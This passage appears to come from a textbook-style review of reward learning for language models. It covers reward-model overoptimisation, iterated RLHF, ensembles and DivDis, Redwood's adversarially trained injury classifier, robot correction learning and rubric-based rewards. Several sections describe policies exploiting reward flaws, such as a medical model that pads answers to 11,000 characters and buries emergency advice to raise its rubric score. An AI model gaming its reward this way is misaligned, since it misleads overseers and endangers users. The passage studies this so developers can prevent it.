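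Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a very low average error and still produce a bad policy. For any fixed data distribution, a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which the resulting policy can be bad. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

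Extending the earlier example, in which one answer in 1,000 was flawed, shows the effect of such a penalty. Suppose a policy writes mediocre answers worth 0, good ones worth 1, and harmful ones worth −10. Harmful answers make up 0.1% of the total, and the rest are split evenly between mediocre and good. The reward model scores mediocre and good answers correctly but gives harmful ones a 2 instead of −10. Its average error is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012, and it misorders about two in every 1,000 random pairs.

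With a penalty of strength b on the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/b) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller b means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty b | Harmful answers | Average score | True quality | Pairs with exactly one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.8% |
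| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | −1.5 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −9.8 | 4.3% |

As optimisation continues, the score keeps rising, but true quality rises and then collapses. Making harmful answers ten times rarer would cut the average error to 0.0012, but a policy optimised hard enough would still write almost only harmful answers.

If the starting policy gave every possible answer a probability of at least q, an average error of ε would limit the error on any single answer to ε/q, and a low enough ε would rule out disaster. This guarantee has little practical value for text because q would be tiny. If each word of a 100-word answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^−30.

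As with the warnings about medicines, a pair can correct the mistake only if its two answers differ in this respect. The last column of the table shows how common such pairs are. Before optimisation, 1,000 random pairs would include two of them, and at b = 0.2 about 350. At b = 0.1 the number drops to 43 because most pairs now compare two harmful answers, so a developer who has optimised this far should pair the new answers with old ones.

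### The corrective loop and its origin

The corrective loop has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labels collected so far.
2. Optimise a policy against it.
3. Sample answers from the new policy.
4. Have people compare these answers with one another or with earlier ones.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones and start again.

This is close to DAgger, the imitation learning algorithm in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, where the learner steered a kart around a track floating in space. A learner trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle,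 so a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the expert then labeled those situations for it.

The theory explains the difference. If a learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake can lead to many more. DAgger's guarantee is that at least one of the learners it produces has an extra cost of at most

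u × T × ε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the average error of the best single rule on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost. With T = 100, u = 1 and both error rates at 0.1%, T²ε is 10, while the part of DAgger's bound that grows with T is 0.1.

The guarantee requires an expert who can give the right action in any situation. Some rule available to the learner must also fit all the collected situations well; otherwise, ε_N is large and the bound is not very informative. The number of rounds must grow roughly with T. Finally, the training method must do nearly as well over time as the best fixed rule. Ross and colleagues ensure this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

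Neural reward models do not have such a loss, although this matters less in practice than in the proof. The assumption about the expert causes a more serious problem. DAgger's expert can supply an action that the learner would never have tried, but a labeller can only choose between the answers shown. If a reward model underrates answers that include a warning about medicines, the policy stops writing warnings, and the new pairs contain none for labellers to prefer. The loop corrects scores that are too high, but it can miss scores that are too low unless someone adds the underrated answers from another source.

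Even if a reward model scores all of the policy's own answers correctly, the policy may still be poor because it misses better answers that the reward model scores too low. Given the other assumptions, DAgger's bound applies to the reward model's error on the answers it is shown, but not to the quality of the policy.

### What repeated rounds achieve

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of repeating the loop. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

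R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

The rounds therefore add β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × β × d, and so does going from two to four, but a fifth round adds only 0.22 × β × d. The loop does not recover quality lost to random noise in the score, which affects α. The formula must fail for very large k, because it predicts unlimited gains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. A gold model with seven billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round, and the researchers trained reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

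Training on the labels from all the rounds together worked best. This could reflect the larger number of labels, but the researchers also trained reward models on the newest labels alone, which were no more numerous than the first round's. When they optimised the policy far beyond its starting point, the first-round policy's gold score became negative, while the later policies' scores stayed positive. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number.

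Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, the policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, so a better reward model does not necessarily repair an overoptimised policy. The models were small and the labels were simulated, so gains could fade at a different point in a commercial system.

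### Uncertainty and disagreement

A developer who can collect only a few labels must choose which of the policy's answers to label. One option is to label the pairs where the reward model's predictions are least certain, meaning closest to 50%. These labels provide the most information if the predictions are well calibrated, but a model can assign a high probability to the wrong answer. The reward model in the example predicts a 73% chance that a harmful answer will beat a good one, and a 50% chance for either of two equally good answers. Labelling the least certain pairs first would start with the equally good answers, where labels would not improve the model because its prediction is already correct.

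Past mistakes can be a better guide to where to collect labels. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) study robots that must learn to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. Their method groups similar situations, measures how far people's feedback in each group differed from what the robot had predicted, and asks more questions where the difference was large. If four groups accounted for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the total difference, 20 questions would be divided 10, 6, 3 and 1. Every group gets at least one question, so the method keeps checking groups without known mistakes. The method assumes that human feedback is accurate, and the researchers tested it only in simulation.

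Another option is to train several reward models and label the answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) finds that ensembles also help during policy training. A cautious developer can train the policy on the lowest of the models' scores, so that an answer has to score well on every model. However, models trained separately on the same data tend to learn the same shortcut, and then they agree on the answers they all score wrongly.

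### Training rules to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) deals with this by training several rules that fit the same labels but disagree elsewhere. In its example, every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. One rule could classify by animal and another by background, and a single label on a cow in the desert shows which rule is right.

Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must predict the known labels correctly. The method also needs unlabelled examples from the cases where people will use the classifier, and training makes the heads' predictions on these as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the background and another could predict the opposite from the same background. A person then labels the examples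 on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, using two heads or two models.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
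|---|---|
| Two models trained separately | 34.8% |
| Two models trained separately, then choosing the better one with new labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels for choosing between two rules help little when both rules rely on the background. Once one head had learned to recognise the birds, four labels from the new cases were enough for DivDis to do better than two methods that retrained a network with 128 labels. DivDis also did well on the paired digits and photographs that Shah and colleagues had used to show that networks ignore a complex feature. Even when the digit and the photograph always agreed in the labelled data, it exceeded 75% accuracy on new combinations, and one label was enough to identify the better head.

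HappyFaces applies the same test to a version of Yudkowsky's smiling-face problem. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI released it in 2022 as a collection of images of faces, each with a word printed on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD", so the labels fit both a rule about expressions and a rule about words. The unlabelled images include smiling faces marked "SAD". A learner passes if it finds both rules. A label on one mismatched image then shows which rule the labeller meant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the opacity of a watermark on photographs of celebrities depends on whether the person is smiling.

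These tests are easier than the original problem because the unlabelled images already contain the mismatch. If the unlabelled data had no molecular smiley faces, training would not push the heads to disagree about them. For a reward model, answers from a newly optimised policy could provide such data, since optimisation pushes the policy towards answers where the score and the intended preference differ.

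Exceptions are also difficult for DivDis. "Prefer the short answer" and "prefer the short answer unless the longer one contains a needed warning" may agree on 999 of 1,000 pairs. The training penalty would discourage the heads from learning these two rules because their predictions are far from independent. DivDis suits cases in which the shortcut and the intended rule use different features and often disagree. Another method did better on a collection of celebrity photographs where the shortcut was not perfectly reliable. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the other method, which was tuned with labels that identified the groups.

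### The injury classifier

People can also search for a model's mistakes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. Most people recognise such injuries, but nobody can easily define the category. The classifier acted as a simple reward model with a cut-off.

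The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of which contained an injury. They then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on the results each time.

| Attack | Training examples added | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors wrote passages to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrased successful passages | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

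The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so all the classifiers trained on the same number of examples.

The training made attacks harder. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the first classifier and 44 minutes to fool the last. With the tool, the time rose from 13 to 26 minutes. The injuries that got past the last classifier were less blatant and more often implied or indirect.

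On ordinary examples, the first and last classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 passages. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected a moderate improvement. To get so few misses, the researchers set a very strict cut-off, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. Raters still judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones.

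In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, published in September 2022, Daniel Ziegler (username dmz) wrote that the team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. He acknowledged that they had fallen short, and gave an example of an egregious failure that remained. The project therefore does not show that adversarial labels can teach a network a whole category, even one much simpler than "a good answer". It doesn't show that they can't, either, because the team made only three rounds of attacks on one fairly small model, and current language models start out much better at recognizing what counts as an injury.

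Doubling the time it takes contractors to find a mistake is progress, but that time measures how hard mistakes are to find, not how many remain. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can also search much longer than a contractor. The methods for choosing labels work best together because each misses different errors.

| What to label | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
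| Answers from the optimised policy | Overrated answers | Underrated answers |
| Pairs the model is unsure about | Distinctions it has only partly learned | Confident mistakes |
| Answers on which separately trained models disagree | Mistakes particular to one model | Shortcuts that all the models share |
| Answers on which rules trained to differ disagree | Shortcuts that often depart from the intended rule | Rare exceptions, and cases absent from the unlabelled data |
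| Passages written to fool the model | Mistakes that people can think of or a tool can suggest | Mistakes outside the attackers' methods |

### When the loop is enough

The loop can succeed without determining the whole preference, as long as it corrects the mistakes that policies actually find and does so faster than new ones appear. Suppose a reward model has 100 exploitable flaws, and each round corrects half of them and introduces five new ones. The number falls to 55, then to about 33, and levels off at 10. If no new flaws were introduced, fewer than one would remain on average after seven rounds. The plateau that Wolf and colleagues observed is consistent with each round introducing new flaws, though it could also have other causes.

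Labellers must also notice the flaws. If they cannot recognise 20 of the original 100, those 20 will remain after any number of rounds, and labels that favour answers with these flaws will strengthen them.

Finally, each kind of mistake has to be safe to make at least once. Ross and colleagues' kart could fall off the track repeatedly because the game put it back. A harmful answer about medicines is similarly safe if a labeller reads it during training, but not if a patient reads it first. Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can safely detect a catastrophic output during training, but that checking every output after release would cost too much. The loop then has to find the serious failures before release, including those too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. A corrective label would come too late for an action whose harm becomes visible only after someone has carried it out.

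## Feedback that says more than which answer is better

If two answers both omit a needed warning about medicines, choosing the better one does not supply it. The labeller could add the warning by editing an answer, or explain in a comment why it matters. Depending on its form, such feedback can show where the fault is, which standard the answer failed, what a better answer looks like, or why the labeller objected. The simplest cases come from robotics, where a person can correct a machine by taking hold of it.

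### Reading a push as evidence

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its planned path goes over a laptop. Someone pushes the arm to one side. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, explain how the robot can learn from the push. The robot gives each path a cost by adding up a few features, each multiplied by a weight, and follows the path with the lowest cost. After a push, it extends the change in position along the rest of the path and compares this corrected path with the planned one. It then adjusts each weight:

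new weight = old weight − step size × (feature total on the corrected path − feature total on the planned path)

Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 on the planned path and 1 on the corrected path, while height above the desk adds up to 4 on the planned path and 5 on the corrected path. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.5, so the robot will keep further from the laptop. The weight on height falls by 0.1, so the robot will also move slightly higher, even though the person may not care about height. Bobu and colleagues avoid such side effects by updating only the feature that changed most, because earlier research found that people correct one feature at a time more easily than several.

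A reward model makes a similar update when it learns from a comparison label, with the chosen answer in place of the corrected path. But with a push, the person creates the better path, so the robot can learn from one it would never have proposed.

Sometimes a person cannot fix one thing without disturbing another. In Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a grocery bag. The person can move only one arm at a time, and moving it away from an obstacle brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. The person then moves the other arm to undo the damage. A robot that interpreted each push separately would conclude from the first one that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead judge each possible set of weights by the whole series of corrections:

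evidence = rewards of the successive corrected paths − γ × effort of all the pushes

Recent paths count more, and γ sets how much effort matters. A set of weights is plausible if the person's pushes produce nearly as much evidence as the best series of pushes would have under those weights. Needless pushes therefore make those weights less plausible. In experiments online and with a real robot, people conveyed their aims better this way than when the robot treated each push separately or used only the final path.

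The robot can also infer too much from feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian compare several feedback formats for teaching a robot to avoid side effects. When a person corrects an action, their robot marks every other action in that situation as unacceptable, though some may have been fine. When a person ranks two safe actions, the person picks one at random and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. In a richer format, the person says how bad each rejected action was, so the robot can learn that breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet.

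### When the robot lacks the feature

The weights can represent only preferences about features the robot already measures. If it measures how far the cup tilts and how high the arm is, but not the distance to the laptop, no choice of weights explains the push. Updating the weights anyway would teach the robot a preference about height that the person doesn't have.

In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot estimates how well its features can explain what the person did. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating and asks for feature traces. The person gives a trace by placing the arm where the missing feature is strongest, above the laptop, and moving it steadily to where the feature no longer matters. A small neural network then learns to output a number that falls along every trace. The robot adds this number as a new feature and uses the original push to set its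 weight.

A trace is an efficient form of feedback because every pair of points on it provides a comparison. A trace with 39 points, the average in the main experiment, provides 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and ten such traces provide 7,410. These comparisons are far from independent, and they are right only if the person moved steadily away.

The researchers compared this method with learning the whole reward from full demonstrations. They tested both across the robot's entire reach, mostly far from the training data. Feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more points. In a simulated version, 12 users with technical backgrounds taught three features with ten traces each. Their features were on average less accurate than an expert's but still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations did.

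The users had been told which feature to teach, so the study does not show that people can identify a missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort. The robot's test for missing features also may not distinguish a careless push from one about an unknown feature, since both are equally hard to explain. Developers of reward models face the same ambiguity when a trained model still contradicts some of its labels.

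Later papers differ on whether it is best to teach features separately. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a robot that starts without features. The person teaches it each feature, then how to combine them. But *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that its method, which learns from several kinds of feedback without separate feature lessons, did better whenever a feature was missing. That comparison used a simulated human with access to the correct reward.

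### Turning real corrections into comparisons

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what a person prefers. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects. They turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. The first ranked the corrected path above the path it replaced. The second ranked each moment before the intervention above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had steadily worsened until the person stepped in.

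Wang and Fitzgerald first tested whether the learned scores could be used to identify where the person wanted the object to go. When they treated the correction as a single comparison between two whole paths, the average error, measured as KL divergence from the right location, was 0.70. Comparing the two paths at 30 matching points reduced it to 0.07. When they replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of features, the error was 1.57 even with the 30 points, so the network's ability to combine features mattered as much as the extra comparisons.

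The moments before the intervention better predicted when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the 30-point method. A model that used both sets did well on both tests, including for people it had not been trained on. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the scores to control a robot, so the experiment does not show whether people would need to correct such a robot less often.

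### Editing the scene

A push changes many things at once, and more pushes of the same kind may not show which one mattered. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) place a cup beside a laptop, so every movement away from one is also a movement away from the other. None of their models learned from such movements that only the laptop mattered. They instead propose a physical version of a counterfactual pair, in which the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the robot's path can't be the explanation, because it has not changed. With these edits, one of their models learned to avoid the laptop and ignore the cup.

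They also taught a conditional preference, to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They gave the models movements away from the laptop with an open cup, and an equal number with a closed cup, marked as showing no preference. Bobu and colleagues' method learned the same rule for both cups, because its input did not include whether the cup was open. Two models that represented the objects and their properties as a graph had almost no error for the closed cup. However, these models tended to avoid too wide an area around the laptop. The researchers also made all the movements and edits themselves.

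### Marking what is wrong with an answer

In text, a labeller can give the same kinds of information without touching anything. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether two medicines are safe together, and the policy replies, "Yes, that is fine," when the combination is dangerous.

| Feedback | What the labeller gives | What it adds to a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A corrected answer with the warning | A better version |
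| Marked passage | "That is fine", marked as a factual error | The place and type of the fault |
| Separate scores | Brevity 5 out of 5, safety 1 out of 5 | The quality that failed |
| Critique | "Together these can cause bleeding" | The reason |
| Rubric | "Warns about the interaction": not met | The criterion that failed |

When a labeller edits an answer, the result is a comparison in which the edited answer is preferred to the original. If the labeller changes only the fault, the two answers form a counterfactual pair. But if the labeller also tidies the prose, the reward model may learn to reward tidy prose.

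In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark irrelevant or repetitive passages, factual errors and missing information in long answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of fault and reported better results than with comparisons of whole answers. If an answer has six sentences and exactly one fault of one of three types, there are 18 possible combinations of sentence and fault. A label that identifies the right one can provide up to 4.2 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison of whole answers. The policy also learns which sentence to change.

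### Scores for separate qualities

A reward model can score an answer on several qualities and combine the scores. ArmoRM, which has eight billion parameters, produces 19 scores, including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. A small additional network weights each score according to the prompt, so the model can reward detail for the question about sleep and brevity for the question about the president. Oprea and Bâra likewise found that the four measurements they added to their reward models had weak effects individually but influenced the predicted preference in combination.

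Separate scores would also help developers find mistakes, provided each score measured what its name suggests. An informal audit of ArmoRM tested this on 800 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Only one of the 19 scores, readability, was higher for the preferred answer in at least 65% of pairs. The helpfulness score was higher for the preferred answer in only 43%. The audit then used pairs from HelpSteer2, a collection in which people rated each quality separately, and kept those whose answers differed mainly in one quality. In these pairs, the verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer 95% of the time, and the helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer 67% of the time.

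The poor results on HH-RLHF are weak evidence that the names are wrong. A verbosity score can measure verbosity perfectly and still be lower for most preferred answers if people dislike verbose ones. Some of the labellers were choosing the less harmful answer, which could also explain the helpfulness score's poor result. The results on targeted pairs are more informative, but the samples were small, with only 35 pairs for complexity. On the 200 pairs about helpfulness, the safety score did better than the helpfulness score, 71% to 67%, but the difference could be chance. The scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 across answers, so a developer could hardly adjust one without changing the other.

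### Critiques and written reasoning

Critiques and written principles give a model reasons why one answer is better. In their review of the field, Oprea and Bâra describe Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which replaces many human comparisons with a language model's judgements, guided by a list of principles. They also describe reward models that learn from their own critiques and models that explain their judgements in words.

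Reasoning before scoring could help with conditional preferences. To judge the answer about the medicines, a model must first work out whether they are dangerous together and then apply the rule about warnings. An ordinary reward model has to do both in a single pass through the network, while a model that reasons in words can write down the intermediate conclusion and use it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses this approach, comparing answers by reasoning under an explicit set of general criteria.

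A judge that writes out its reasons can still be inconsistent. In the RMGAP tests, rewording a request changed the answer rankings given by large language models more often than those given by a small ordinary reward model. A judge can also write a sound explanation and then give a score that depends on something else, such as the answer's length. Changing the length and asking for a new score would reveal this, but reading the explanation would not.

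### Rubrics and who writes them

A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a judge, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets each one. Developers then combine the verdicts into a reward, most often with a weighted sum:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a different rubric for every prompt. A language model wrote seven to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a good answer as a reference. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well because it didn't cover what mattered for particular prompts.

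They tested the method on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria that physicians wrote. In the comparison below, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which had worked better than a weighted sum.

| What the policy learned from | Score on 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
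| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms ratings with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Much of the improvement comes from the reference answers, which add 7.8 points without a rubric and 3.9 with one. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on them. Still, a language model given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people, which could save experts a lot of time.

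None of these baselines was a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Skill-RM* comes closer to that test because it compares a judge that follows a written evaluation procedure with a Skywork reward model. The two scored about the same on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Those benchmarks test the choice between finished answers, so the scores don't show which would train a better policy.

### How the verdicts become a reward

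*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes how weights can come from the people who design the rubric, from preference data, from correlations among the criteria or from adjustments during training. A criterion's weight may not match its actual influence on the total, even when the judge is always right about which answers meet the criterion. Suppose a judge scoring each criterion from 0 to 1 gives 0.9 to accurate answers and 0.1 to inaccurate ones, but 0.7 to clear answers and 0.5 to unclear ones. With equal weights, accuracy counts four times as much as clarity. Yes-or-no verdicts remove this problem but produce many ties. For example, ten equally weighted criteria allow only 11 different totals.

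Answers with equal totals can also have different faults. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a statistical method from school testing that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality. A criterion then counts for more the better it distinguishes the policy's current answers. The resulting policy scored 1.7 points higher on average than one from standard training. Criteria can also overlap, as *CDRRM* (2026) finds in many machine-written rubrics. If two criteria both reward citing a source, citation counts twice.

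Separate verdicts preserve information that a comparison discards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can use these verdicts to find the criteria on which a judge makes mistakes.

### An exception that a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose a rubric for yes-or-no questions about combining medicines has three criteria: the answer is correct, it is short, and it contains a warning. People want the warning when the medicines are dangerous together, even if it makes the answer longer. Otherwise, they want the short answer.

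If both answers are correct, the first preference requires a larger weight on the warning than on shortness, and the second requires the opposite, so no fixed weights satisfy both. The rubric has the same defect as a scoring layer that applies one weight for length to every prompt.

Rewriting the third criterion as "contains a warning if the medicines are dangerous together" solves the problem, because an answer about medicines that are safe together then meets it automatically. The table gives correctness a weight of 3, shortness a weight of 1 and the conditional warning a weight of 2.

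| Medicines | Answer | Correct | Short | Warns if needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous together | Short, no warning | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Dangerous together | Longer, with warning | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Safe together | Short, no warning | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Safe together | Longer, with warning | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The better answer now wins in both cases, but the judge has to know which medicines are dangerous together. If each prompt has its own rubric, the rubric writer needs that knowledge instead and can include the warning only where it is needed. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also builds a graph of the dependencies among a rubric's criteria, so that the reward can account for them.

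A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious omission. Suppose the rubric gains three optional criteria, each with a weight of 1, for advice about food, missed doses and storage. A long answer that gives all this advice but omits the warning scores 3 + 3 = 6, while one with the warning and none of the extras scores 5. To prevent this, some developers use a gate, which sets the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives no reward if an answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, combines a gate with conditional criteria and leaves any that do not apply out of both sums.

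### Training a policy on a rubric

An experiment with medical questions shows how damaging these trade-offs can be. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on rubric rewards and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

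| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. The policy's answers became four times as long. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance appeared only after more than 2,000 characters.

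The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an additional medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. This showed, before any training, that a policy could raise its reward by dropping that advice and naming another item.

Grouping the criteria changes this incentive. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, so the benefit of meeting an easy criterion depends on whether the answer meets the others. If the policy gets the key decision right 10% of the time and always meets the remaining criteria, an easy criterion in that group is worth, on average, only 10% of the group's weight. Failure clauses cancel a group's credit under specified conditions, such as when the answer delays urgent care.

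The paper attributes the collapse to adding up criteria, and rejects the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues gave for a similar case, that the rubrics omitted important faults. The evidence supports part of this. Changing how the verdicts were combined, but not the wording of the criteria, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. However, the best method in the table recovered only 38%. Putting all the criteria into one group, which leaves nothing to trade off, gave about the same appropriateness, 36.9. Missing criteria could therefore plausibly explain much of the remaining loss, since even the improved rubrics let the policy add unrequested material.

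With strict grouping into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that the training method compared had identical rewards, so the policy could learn nothing from them. A weighted sum helps training by rewarding partial progress, but it also allows an answer's strengths to offset a serious fault.

The same model scored 66.3 for appropriateness after training to copy written answers from the data set, higher than with any of these rewards. Its coverage was about the same as with the best rubric method. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, copying expert answers had given the worst result. The quality or style of the written answers may explain the difference. Copying also lowered the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, and an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on difficult science questions by 12 points.

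These appropriateness scores come from a language model, not from clinicians. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained medical model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in 94%. On science questions, however, one judge almost always preferred the trained model, while the other usually preferred the untrained one. Both preferred the trained model for writing, where appropriateness scores had risen.

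### What the extra detail costs

There is little evidence on how much longer detailed feedback takes people to give. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot weighs the information in each format against the effort it takes the person, but they assume that this effort is specified in advance. Users in Bobu and colleagues' study each gave ten traces for every feature, which would be a lot of work with dozens of features. For text, an expert may need several minutes to write a good rubric or critique. Detailed feedback is most worthwhile when the same rubric can score many answers, or when one explanation settles a case that would otherwise need many comparisons.

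Automated judging is cheap by comparison. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of about $12 for 50 training steps, or about a tenth of a cent per answer, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The cost grows with the number of criteria if the judge checks each one separately. The average rubric score on a separate set of prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the higher score came from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on those same prompts, so it probably overstates the gain.

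People who agree on an overall choice may still disagree about the details. If two raters agree on each of ten criteria 95% of the time, independently of the other criteria, they agree on all ten only 60% of the time. Mistakes by the judge compound in the same way when an answer must satisfy every criterion in a group. If the judge recognises each satisfied criterion 95% of the time, a perfect answer will pass a group of four only 81% of the time. Precise wording can reduce these errors, but a vague criterion such as "clear and appropriately cautious" does not resolve the original disagreement.

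Training can make a judge's mistakes more common, because the policy learns to write answers that the judge misreads. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria that a different judge failed. That share rose to nearly half after training on the weighted sum. *Bank-World* limits the problem by letting a program overrule the judge on some criteria, such as whether the agent carried out a required action, but a program cannot check whether medical advice is buried in irrelevant text.

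Criteria that nobody thought of are harder to handle. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats any one rubric as an uncertain estimate of what people want and describes reward hacking as overfitting to that estimate. Scoring with several different rubrics could therefore help, unless they all omit the same criterion.

Ordinary comparisons can reveal what a rubric omits, because a labeller reacts to the whole answer. A labeller who saw the 11,000-character reply about the baby's fever next to a short, clear one could prefer the short one even if no criterion mentioned length. When the rubric's total and the labeller's choice disagree, either the labeller has made a mistake or the rubric is missing something, and asking the labeller to explain the choice can help a developer find out which.

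## When the labels themselves are wrong

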